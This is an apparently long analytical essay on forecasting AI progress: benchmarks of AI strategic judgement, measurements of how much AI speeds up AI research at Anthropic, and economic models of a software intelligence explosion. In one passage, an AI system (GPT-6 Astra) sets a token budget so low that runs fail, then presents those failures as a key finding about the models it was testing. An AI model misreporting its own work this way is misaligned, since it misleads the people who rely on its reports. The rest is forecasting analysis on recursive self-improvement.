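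Realistic wargames have no agreed winner. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The study can't show whose choices were better, because nobody knows how the crisis would really have ended. Agreement with experts is also an unsuitable target, because an AI with better judgement than theirs would sometimes disagree with them.

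### Predicting science and doing research work

Choosing which research to fund is a strategic decision that leaves a public record. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 scientific advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. Six models answered questions about whether an advance would happen, by what method and when. The newest, GPT-5.4, picked the right method from four options 79% of the time. It was right about whether an advance would happen 49% of the time, worse than the 57% it would have got by always answering no. Its predicted dates were on average 9.5 months too late.

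These results are less damning than they look. GPT-5.4 was also right only about half the time on whether advances from before the end of its training data would happen, so foreseeing the future isn't the only difficulty. Many of the questions depend on fine details, such as exactly how a drug acts on a receptor. The test's design partly explains the late dates. Every advance in it had happened by March 2026, so even a well-calibrated forecaster, who gives some probability to later dates, would look too late on average. GPT-5.4 is also well behind the models of December 2026.

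Epoch AI tested newer models on its own employees' work, such as planning research projects and designing charts. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or send back all of that work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token budget so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An error like this is more worrying for a strategist than a clumsy chart, because anyone relying on the report would draw the wrong conclusion.

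In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. No model met the employee standard on any task, and the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. But Epoch had already removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably. If a test drops the tasks that AI masters, the finding that no model met the standard is weaker evidence about progress than it seems. The result is still consistent with METR's finding that models do worse on open-ended work that needs judgement.

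### Two ways to set a date

One way to estimate when AI will reach superhuman strategic judgement is to extrapolate from a proxy measure. Extrapolation worked well for ForecastBench, where several systems were about level with superforecasters a few months before the projected date. But that date applies only to short questions with clear answers. The models of November still failed every task at Epoch, which is evidence against concluding that AI matched the best strategists in July 2026.

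A substitute measure with little history can also produce almost any forecast date. Between Epoch's October and November rounds, the leading Fable model's score rose from 65% to 82%, while Astra's stayed at 65%. If the tasks and grading were the same, extending these trends in a straight line would put Fable at 100% just over a month after the November round and keep Astra at 65% indefinitely.

The other way is to infer the date of superhuman strategy from the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). This requires no measure of strategy, but TED-AI only has to beat top experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, and strategy could be an exception. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of TED-AI by mid-2028, and a 70% chance that it will include strategic judgement from the start. The chance that TED-AI brings superhuman strategy by mid-2028 is then 35%, so treating the two dates as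 the same is too optimistic. It could also be too pessimistic, since strategic skill might arrive before TED-AI.

Predicting when AI will be able to run a power plant or conduct diplomacy from the arrival of AGI is less reliable when AGI is defined more loosely. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but defines AGI by intellectual tasks on a computer and explicitly excludes dealing with the physical world and with other people. Running a power plant requires dealing with the physical world, and diplomacy is mostly dealing with other people. A forecaster who used the arrival of AGI in that sense as the date for either would be assuming abilities that the definition excludes.

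## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

The invented forecasters Mara and Felix agree about the Automated Coder but not about what follows it, mainly because they disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research. Felix expects superintelligence ten years after automated coding, and Mara expects it after six months. If the same progress would take ten years at the old rate, Mara's forecast requires AI to multiply that rate by 20 on average. No measurement from 2026 is close to 20, but a multiple of 2 that was still rising would favour Mara, while a multiple of 1.1 would favour Felix.

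People use "speed-up" for two quantities. The *acceleration of progress* is how much faster AI capabilities as a whole improve than they did in an earlier period. *Labour uplift* is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Labour uplift is the larger number, because researchers who work ten times faster still have to wait for their experiments to run on chips.

### Trials with and without AI

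The cleanest way to measure labour uplift is to randomly choose which tasks people may use AI for, then compare how long the tasks take. METR ran a trial like this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

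Those tools are long out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the trial's data were unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on any one task.

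The refusals make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI cuts half of all ten-hour tasks to one hour and the other half to eight hours. One task of each kind then takes nine hours in total instead of twenty, an uplift of 2.2. If developers keep the first kind out of the trial because they don't want to risk doing it by hand, the measured uplift is only 1.25. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the newer models speed developers up materially, probably by more than the raw data suggest. Trials like this get harder to run as AI gets more useful, so nobody has an equally clean measurement for the models of late 2026.

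### What staff report and what they produce

Asking people how much AI speeds up their work is easier than measuring it directly, but "four times as productive" can mean many things. In April 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research responded to a fourfold figure from Anthropic with *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which offers a strict definition. By that definition, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one where its technical staff have no AI but do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought an uplift that large very unlikely.

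The reported figures have risen steeply. LessWrong user wunan mentions an earlier Anthropic survey in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. In October 2026, staff answered informal emoji polls on the company's chat system. Brinsa reports that, on average, they said they worked about 12 times as fast with the company's best internal model.

The surveys covered different groups and may have asked different questions, so this rise is weaker evidence than it would be if people always exaggerated by the same factor. METR called the October polls very loose evidence. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May, it found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one, which matters in a small sample.

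Counting output avoids relying on self-assessment. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When code takes less effort to produce, people produce more of it, including code that wasn't worth writing by hand. Even so, Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone give an uplift above 2.

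More code doesn't always mean more finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but part of the gain didn't reach the firms' output. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. At an AI company, waiting for experiments could similarly reduce the gain.

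The share of work that AI does provides a rough check on the polls. In August, AI completed 26% of research and development tasks at Anthropic under supervision. If those tasks made up 26% of working time and supervising them took no time, handing them over would give an uplift of only 1.35 (1 divided by 0.74). For an uplift of 12, AI would also have to make people about nine times faster at everything else. The share may have grown by October, and AI also helps with tasks it can't finish alone, but the polls still look too high.

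### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A bend in a capability trend directly measures the acceleration of progress, but it appears late because progress becomes visible only in finished models. METR (2026) noted in July that working out how much of the progress came from AI also requires estimating how much human researchers and extra training compute contributed. Outsiders seldom have the data to make these estimates.

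According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It saw scores for unreleased models but didn't test those models itself.

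METR compared the growth of the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, before and after October 2025. The earlier period starts in March 2024.

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
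| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The choice matters because AECI points, like ECI points, have no natural size. If the index puts the hardest tasks further apart, recent models seem to have improved faster. A value of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration.

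METR also based its judgement on evidence it could not publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

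That is a good commercial reason, and arguably a good safety reason too, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Publishing the hidden evidence might not have settled the argument, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and the METR team was not unanimous.

METR guessed that AI caused a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Under the 1.9-fold estimate, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

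*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) states the finding more cautiously, saying METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

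All of these estimates concern well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Progress on messier work may have accelerated less.

There are reasons for some caution about METR's conclusions. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of the METR team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. But METR disclosed these details itself, and its conclusions were unfavourable to Anthropic. It found that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

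### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates the size of this researcher speedup in three steps.

The first step is to separate progress in algorithms from growth in computing power. AI capabilities depend on *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Faster research improves only the algorithms. In the example from Anthropic's policy, compute and algorithms normally contribute equally, so doubling the overall rate of progress without faster growth in compute means improving algorithms at three times the old rate. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds of progress, 2.5 times the old rate is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times the old rate, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

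The second step separates researchers from their experiments. Cotra uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

rate of algorithmic progress = L^α × C^(1−α)

Here L is research labour, C is computing power for experiments, and α is the weight on labour. If labour and computing power matter equally, α is one half and the rate is the square root of L × C. If C stays fixed, doubling the rate takes 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 9 times as much.

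The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that progresses faster also uses up its easy ideas faster. Normally, growth in staff and computing power makes up for this, but neither grows faster just because AI has sped up research. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10 after several months, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

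| Step | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | About 2 times as fast | METR's estimate is right |
| Algorithmic progress | 2 to 3 times as fast | AI causes most of the acceleration, and training compute grows at its old rate |
| Labour uplift at the start | 4 to 9 | Labour and experiment compute matter equally |
| Labour uplift now | About 10 | Ideas get harder to find, and human staff and compute grow at their old rates |

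The 4-to-9 range depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. It falls to 2.7 to 4.8 if labour's weight is 70%, and rises to 10 to 39 if it is 30%. The formula also assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for scarce computing power. If experiments were a hard limit, no amount of labour uplift could have doubled progress.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of METR figure. If chips and algorithms normally contribute equally and AI causes 80% of the acceleration, METR's 1.9 implies an uplift of about 6 before the third step. Under the same assumptions, the figure of 1.4 for all developers implies 2.7, and the extremes of 1.1 and 2.9 imply 1.3 and 16.

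Cotra observes that an uplift of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. But the calculation can give almost any answer between 1.3 and 16, so a match with one emoji poll is weak confirmation. Poll respondents probably overestimate the uplift, too. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had made them 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 12 by that factor gives 8, though nobody knows whether the same correction applies to Anthropic's staff.

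The two numbers may also measure different things. Cotra's tenfold uplift means that researchers do everything ten times faster. That would produce more progress than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way. Staff who answered the poll were judging their own work, and may have been thinking of the tasks where AI helps most. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. If the ideas they used to skip were the least promising, running ten times as many experiments produces less than ten times as much progress.

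### Did Anthropic speed up or catch up?

The writer nostalgebraist instead attributes the upward bend in Anthropic's curve in late 2025 to a one-time gain from reasoning training, a gain OpenAI had already made. If that is right, the curve would have bent upwards even if AI had done nothing to speed up research.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the best models from other developers gain 20 points a year throughout. Anthropic is slower to adopt reasoning training and gains only 15 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025, which leaves it about 8 points behind. It then adopts the training and gains 28 points in a year, which closes the gap. An analyst who looks only at Anthropic's models would find a 1.9-fold acceleration, even though nothing in the industry has sped up. The following year, Anthropic's gain falls back to 20 points.

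Several findings fit this reading. Epoch AI found that the best score from any developer began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged. The industry's acceleration therefore came about a year and a half before Anthropic's. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate at Anthropic among the ways it could be wrong, and its estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes all developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

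Catching up probably doesn't explain everything, because it alone would produce a figure of 1.0 for all developers together, and METR found 1.4. The remainder could come from AI, since other companies also use AI in their research. METR's attribution is also compatible with both explanations, since a one-time gain could have started the acceleration in late 2025 and AI could have sustained it a year later. METR's reasons for the attribution are redacted, so outsiders can't check how well it ruled out a slow catch-up.

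Another possibility is that most of the bend comes from a single model family. Mythos appeared to be a big jump over the earlier Opus models, and a company can produce such a jump by training a much larger model, without doing research any faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone fit a single step at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) The counterargument is that scores for newer, unreleased models kept rising too fast for a single step. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is evidence against a one-off jump, but weaker evidence against catching up, which could take a year or more.

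In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redraws METR's graph in several ways to see how much the trend depends on the choice of line. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to start affecting research raises the multiple to 1.69. Under the assumptions used above, a multiple of 1.63 implies a labour uplift of about 4, compared with about 6 for METR's main estimate.

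When dprkay leaves out Mythos, the other models improve at about 35 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos line. The two lines would soon cross, so at least one rate can't last. Part of the explanation may be *distillation*, in which a company trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. The difference between the two lines' rates could also be noise, since the error bars are large.

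Another possible explanation for the acceleration is hiring. Of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment, two mentioned hiring, and one called it probably the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. That growth could explain an acceleration only if it sped up, or if the new researchers were unusually good. Another researcher favoured an explanation that the assessment redacts, describing it only as a "non-AI factor".

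### Data that would separate the readings

The two main explanations make different predictions about several things that somebody could measure.

| Measurement | If AI is speeding up research | If Anthropic was catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AECI over the next year | Keeps its new pace or speeds up | Slows to the pace of other developers |
| Scores with reasoning switched off | Also bend upwards | Bend much less |
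| OpenAI's internal scores | Speed up as its researchers rely more on AI | Show no similar bend in late 2025 or 2026 |
| Training compute needed for a fixed level of ability | Keeps falling faster than it used to | Falls sharply once, then at the old rate |

Anyone can wait for Anthropic's scores over the next year, but they will arrive late for people who have to prepare. They could also mislead, since new hires might keep Anthropic's growth high. The training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability is the most useful measurement in the table because it isolates algorithmic progress. Anthropic let METR see estimates of algorithmic progress but did not let it publish them. Publishing an index of those estimates, without the technical details, would still let outsiders see whether the improvement came in one step.

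None of this would separate AI's contribution from that of better or more numerous researchers. To do that, a company could give a new internal model to a random half of its research teams and make the others wait a month. Employees can't opt out as easily as METR's volunteers did, so the selection problem would be smaller. But the teams would still share ideas and code, which would make the model's effect look smaller than it is, and a month is a short time for judging whether research has paid off.

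## Modelling how fast progress could become

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. To judge whether the pace will stay at double the earlier rate or climb to twenty times it, forecasters write the feedback loop as an equation and work out what it implies. Most start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth.

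### The basic equation

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power. In Jones's model, applied to AI:

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

L is research labour and k is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 0.6, doubling the staff makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 29% if the staff stays the same.

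Each doubling of labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and each doubling of efficiency divides it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore stays constant if efficiency doubles λ/β times for every doubling of labour. This ratio, called r or the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

Now suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. With a fixed stock of chips, the equation becomes:

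growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1. If λ is smaller, progress slows down because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce.

The table uses λ = 0.6 and assumes the first doubling takes six months, which is close to METR's estimate that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026.

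| β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 20 doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.81 | 31 months | 32 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 67 months | 90 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 10 years | No limit |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 1.07 | 21 years | No limit |

Twenty doublings make software about a million times as efficient. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) cites a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a company might then have 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast. In his guess, each would also surpass the top human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses a median one.

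If that counts as superintelligence, the equation gives Felix's ten-year takeoff at r = 1. Mara's six-month takeoff requires all 20 doublings in that time, which even r = 2 achieves only if the first doubling takes just over one month instead of six. An r above 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. At r = 1.2, progress in the equation accelerates forever, but the million-fold gain still takes more than five years. The length of the takeoff depends as much on how much research speeds up when AI takes over as on whether it keeps speeding up afterwards.

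### Why the curve doesn't reach infinity

In the first two rows of the table, an infinite number of doublings fits into a finite time. Readers don't have to expect this to happen, because it follows from assuming that every improvement feeds back into research instantly. In practice, a better training method helps only after the company has used it to build something.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*. If this can't fall below some minimum, the loop can run only a finite number of times before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount of capability, however large, so the total by that date is finite too. Capability can become infinite only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough, as in a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In his model, AI researchers take two years to double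 computing speed, which makes them twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

Real generation times range from decades for a new way of making chips, to months for a better pretraining method, to seconds for changes to the software around a model. The loops that take seconds probably run out of improvements quickly unless the model itself changes.

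Suppose β is 0.3, each generation doubles efficiency, and no generation can take less than a month. The minimum starts to matter at the tenth doubling, about 27 months in. After that, efficiency doubles every month, which multiplies it about 4,000-fold a year. A minimum generation time therefore keeps efficiency from becoming infinite in a finite time, but takeoff could still feel almost as sudden as it would without the minimum.

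The curve later flattens because there is a limit to what silicon chips, neural networks and the available data can provide. It's hard to say how far away those limits are. One estimate involves an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. It is discussed in *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI. James Tillman, a researcher there, doubts the scaling law behind the estimate.

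*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also warns against reading too much into a few months of data. A capability measure that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would seem to be heading for infinity, but it would never get there if that pattern continued. The equation is also very sensitive when r is near 1, about where the estimates lie, and the measurements are rough.

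Even a completed explosion in efficiency might not produce superintelligence, because it isn't clear that unlimited computing power would give systems built with today's methods good judgement on tasks whose results nobody can check.

### The AI Futures Model

The basic equation treats research as a single kind of work. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model divides it into coding and *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In this model, progress goes through three stages.

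| Stage | From and to | What drives it | Main judgement calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Today to the Automated Coder | Growth in effective compute, which lengthens time horizons | The horizon an Automated Coder needs, and whether doublings get easier |
| Research taste | Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | Better choice of experiments | How good AI's taste is at the start, and how fast it improves |
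| Feedback | Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence | Better taste produces better AI, which has better taste | Whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find |

The model begins with projections of a leading company's chips and staff. It relates METR's time horizons to effective compute rather than to calendar time, so a slowdown in chip purchases delays the Automated Coder, and AI help with research brings it forward. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more coding tasks. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run. The model multiplies this number by research taste to get research effort, which raises software efficiency, and the cycle repeats.

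Once AI does the coding, chips for experiments become the bottleneck, and better research taste gets more out of the same chips. In the model, a top human researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as a median researcher does. Nobody knows whether this pattern continues for an AI whose taste is far beyond any human's.

In what the project calls a *taste-only singularity*, better taste alone, with no extra chips or coding, makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. The condition is similar to r > 1, in that taste must double often enough, per doubling of effective compute, to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. With median inputs, taste improves slightly too slowly, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. Because the inputs are uncertain, the project runs the model many times with different values,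 and the doublings get faster in 38% of those runs.

Takeoff can be quick even in the other 62%, because the company keeps adding chips. With inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, the chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence was 26% within a year and 43% within three years. Lifland then raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, which could make a substantial difference within a year.

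For the Automated Coder itself, the model's median with the same inputs was late 2030. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, and gave an 80% range from mid-2027 to 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo used different inputs, got 2029 and moved it to 2030. The forecasts depend heavily on these adjustments, and Lifland's moved the date by more than the difference between the two forecasters' model results. Both forecasts are from December 2025, and the project has since replaced them.

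### Simpler models

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) responds to this complexity. Thomas Kwa built its model in about 15 hours with eight parameters; he counts 33 in the AI Futures Model. His main complaint is about time horizons. One parameter in the AI Futures Model determines whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

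Kwa leaves time horizons out and instead asks what fraction of AI research tasks, f, AI can do. Humans concentrate on the rest, so the labour on each remaining task is multiplied by 1/(1−f). At 50% automation that factor is 2, and at 99% it is 100. The core equation, in the notation used above, is:

growth rate of A = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × A^(−β)

L is now human labour only, and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ set how much each contributes. The fraction f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but never quite reaches 100%. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25–50% of the work in January 2026, and that staff double and computing power grows 2.6-fold each year until 2029, after which both grow more slowly.

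The median date for 99% automation is in the second half of 2032. In most runs, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times today's. Much of the speedup in this model comes from chips. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, the exponent on labour, α, is about 0.21, so a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only about 2.6 times as fast.

METR's later findings at Anthropic are hard to reconcile with that weight. If α is 0.21, AI would have to multiply labour by about 26 to double the pace of software progress. That would mean automating 96% of the work, but AI completed only 26% of tasks at Anthropic in August. Either labour's weight is higher than Kwa assumed in February, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

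Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. Agreement among the models is weaker support for the method than it sounds, because Kwa took many of the inputs from other timelines models and from asking around, so the models partly share the same guesses. Testing the model on earlier years isn't feasible either, because AI did little AI research before 2025.

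Kwa's model also can't produce the fastest takeoffs, since it excludes both full automation and superhuman taste. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lets modellers vary the first of these limits. It separates two effects of better AI: more research work per chip, and fewer tasks that only humans can do. If research requires every task to be done, a billion copies of an AI that can't design experiments will still have to wait for humans to design them. More efficient software then adds little until a more capable model takes over the remaining tasks. The basic equation leaves out this bottleneck because it assumes that AI already does every task.

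A toy model by Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model and now works at Forethought, is at the other extreme. Lifland and colleagues report that, as of November 2026, it puts superintelligence about a year away if there is a software-only singularity. Whether there will be one is the most disputed question. A forecaster who thinks it has a 40% chance should give this fast path only 40% and needs another model for the remaining 60%.

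Lifland and colleagues also reused the AI Futures Model by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, to match METR's findings. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. Filtering is a sensible way to bring new evidence into a complicated model, but that speedup had less than a 4% chance even in the version with the most aggressive inputs. The remaining runs are therefore extreme cases, in which some of the model's assumptions have probably already failed.

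### How large a software explosion could be

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. After that, only software improves. Their central estimate of r was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With λ at 0.6, progress would slow quickly at the low end of that range, where each doubling would take 87% longer than the one before, and accelerate explosively at the high end, where each would take 26% less time.

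Davidson and Houlden gave a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen in under a year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. Mara's forecast is more extreme because it requires ten years of progress in six months and starts the clock earlier, at the Automated Coder. Davidson and Houlden also roughly calculated a 20% chance that the explosion would be faster than in the median scenario of *AI 2027*. They describe the whole exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

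### Experiments need chips

The basic equation leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. One way to include them is to weight labour and experiment compute separately, as Cotra did. If labour's weight is γ and the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed, λ becomes γλ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets γ at 0.7, because about 70% of spending on research and development goes on labour. The most explosive row of the earlier table, with β = 0.3, then takes 75 months instead of 32 to complete all its doublings, and the β = 0.5 row no longer accelerates. With Cotra's equal weights, even the β = 0.3 row only doubles at a steady pace. AI companies spend unusually heavily on chips, so 0.7 may be too high for them.

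Progress can be very fast even at a steady pace. Thirty copies thinking 30 times as fast provide about 900 times the labour. With λ = 0.6 and equal weights, that immediately speeds up research nearly eightfold. Twenty doublings that would have taken ten years then take about 16 months, without further acceleration.

Fixed weights assume that enough labour can always make up for scarce chips. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Labour can readily replace compute when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1 the two are complements, and extra labour eventually achieves nothing. At zero, research needs them in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. The table shows how σ affects research speed when labour and compute start with equal weights and compute doesn't change.

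| σ | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.87 | 7 times | About 100 times |
| 0.75 | 4.5 times | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |

Kwa's model sets σ at 1, and the AI Futures Model's median is about 0.87. The two values give similar results over a modest range, but only the lower one implies a ceiling.

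The best-known attempt to measure σ, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), gave two opposite answers from data on AI companies' research compute and wages. In the baseline model, labour and compute were strong substitutes. In a second model, which allowed for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, σ was about zero. The second model counts how many frontier-sized experiments a company can run, instead of how much compute it has. If a company gets ten times as many chips but a realistic experiment becomes ten times as large, it can run no more experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu stress that the data are limited, and propose randomised trials to settle the question.

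Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the acceleration at Anthropic counts against the most extreme bottleneck view, because progress sped up, apparently mostly thanks to AI, without faster growth in training compute. The acceleration doesn't test the more moderate view that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. By the arithmetic behind the table, doubling the pace of algorithmic research takes 4 times the labour if σ is 1, where the speed-up has no ceiling, and about 5 times if σ is 0.75, where research can never go more than 8 times as fast. Nobody can measure labour uplift precisely enough to tell 4 from 5.

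AI researchers might also need less compute if they chose better experiments or ran them at a smaller scale. But some discoveries only help much in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times. Anyone who looks back over several years and credits the whole factor of 4 to research will overestimate what researchers could achieve without more chips. Davidson guesses that companies compare algorithms every few months, during which scale changes little, so the error should be small. The data needed to check this are private, and Davidson asks the companies to publish them.

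Automated AI researchers also need chips to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for running them, for their experiments and for training the next model as separate inputs, any of which could run short. A company that used all its chips to run automated researchers would have none left for their experiments. Training data is another input that could run short.

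### Harder ideas and slow construction

People often object that the easy discoveries will run out. The basic equation already includes this as β, so the strength of the objection depends on how large β is. If λ is 0.6, Kwa's range for β of 0.3 to 1 gives an r between 0.6 and 2, so past research doesn't settle whether an explosion would happen. β might also rise as software approaches its limits, in which case an explosion would start and then fade.

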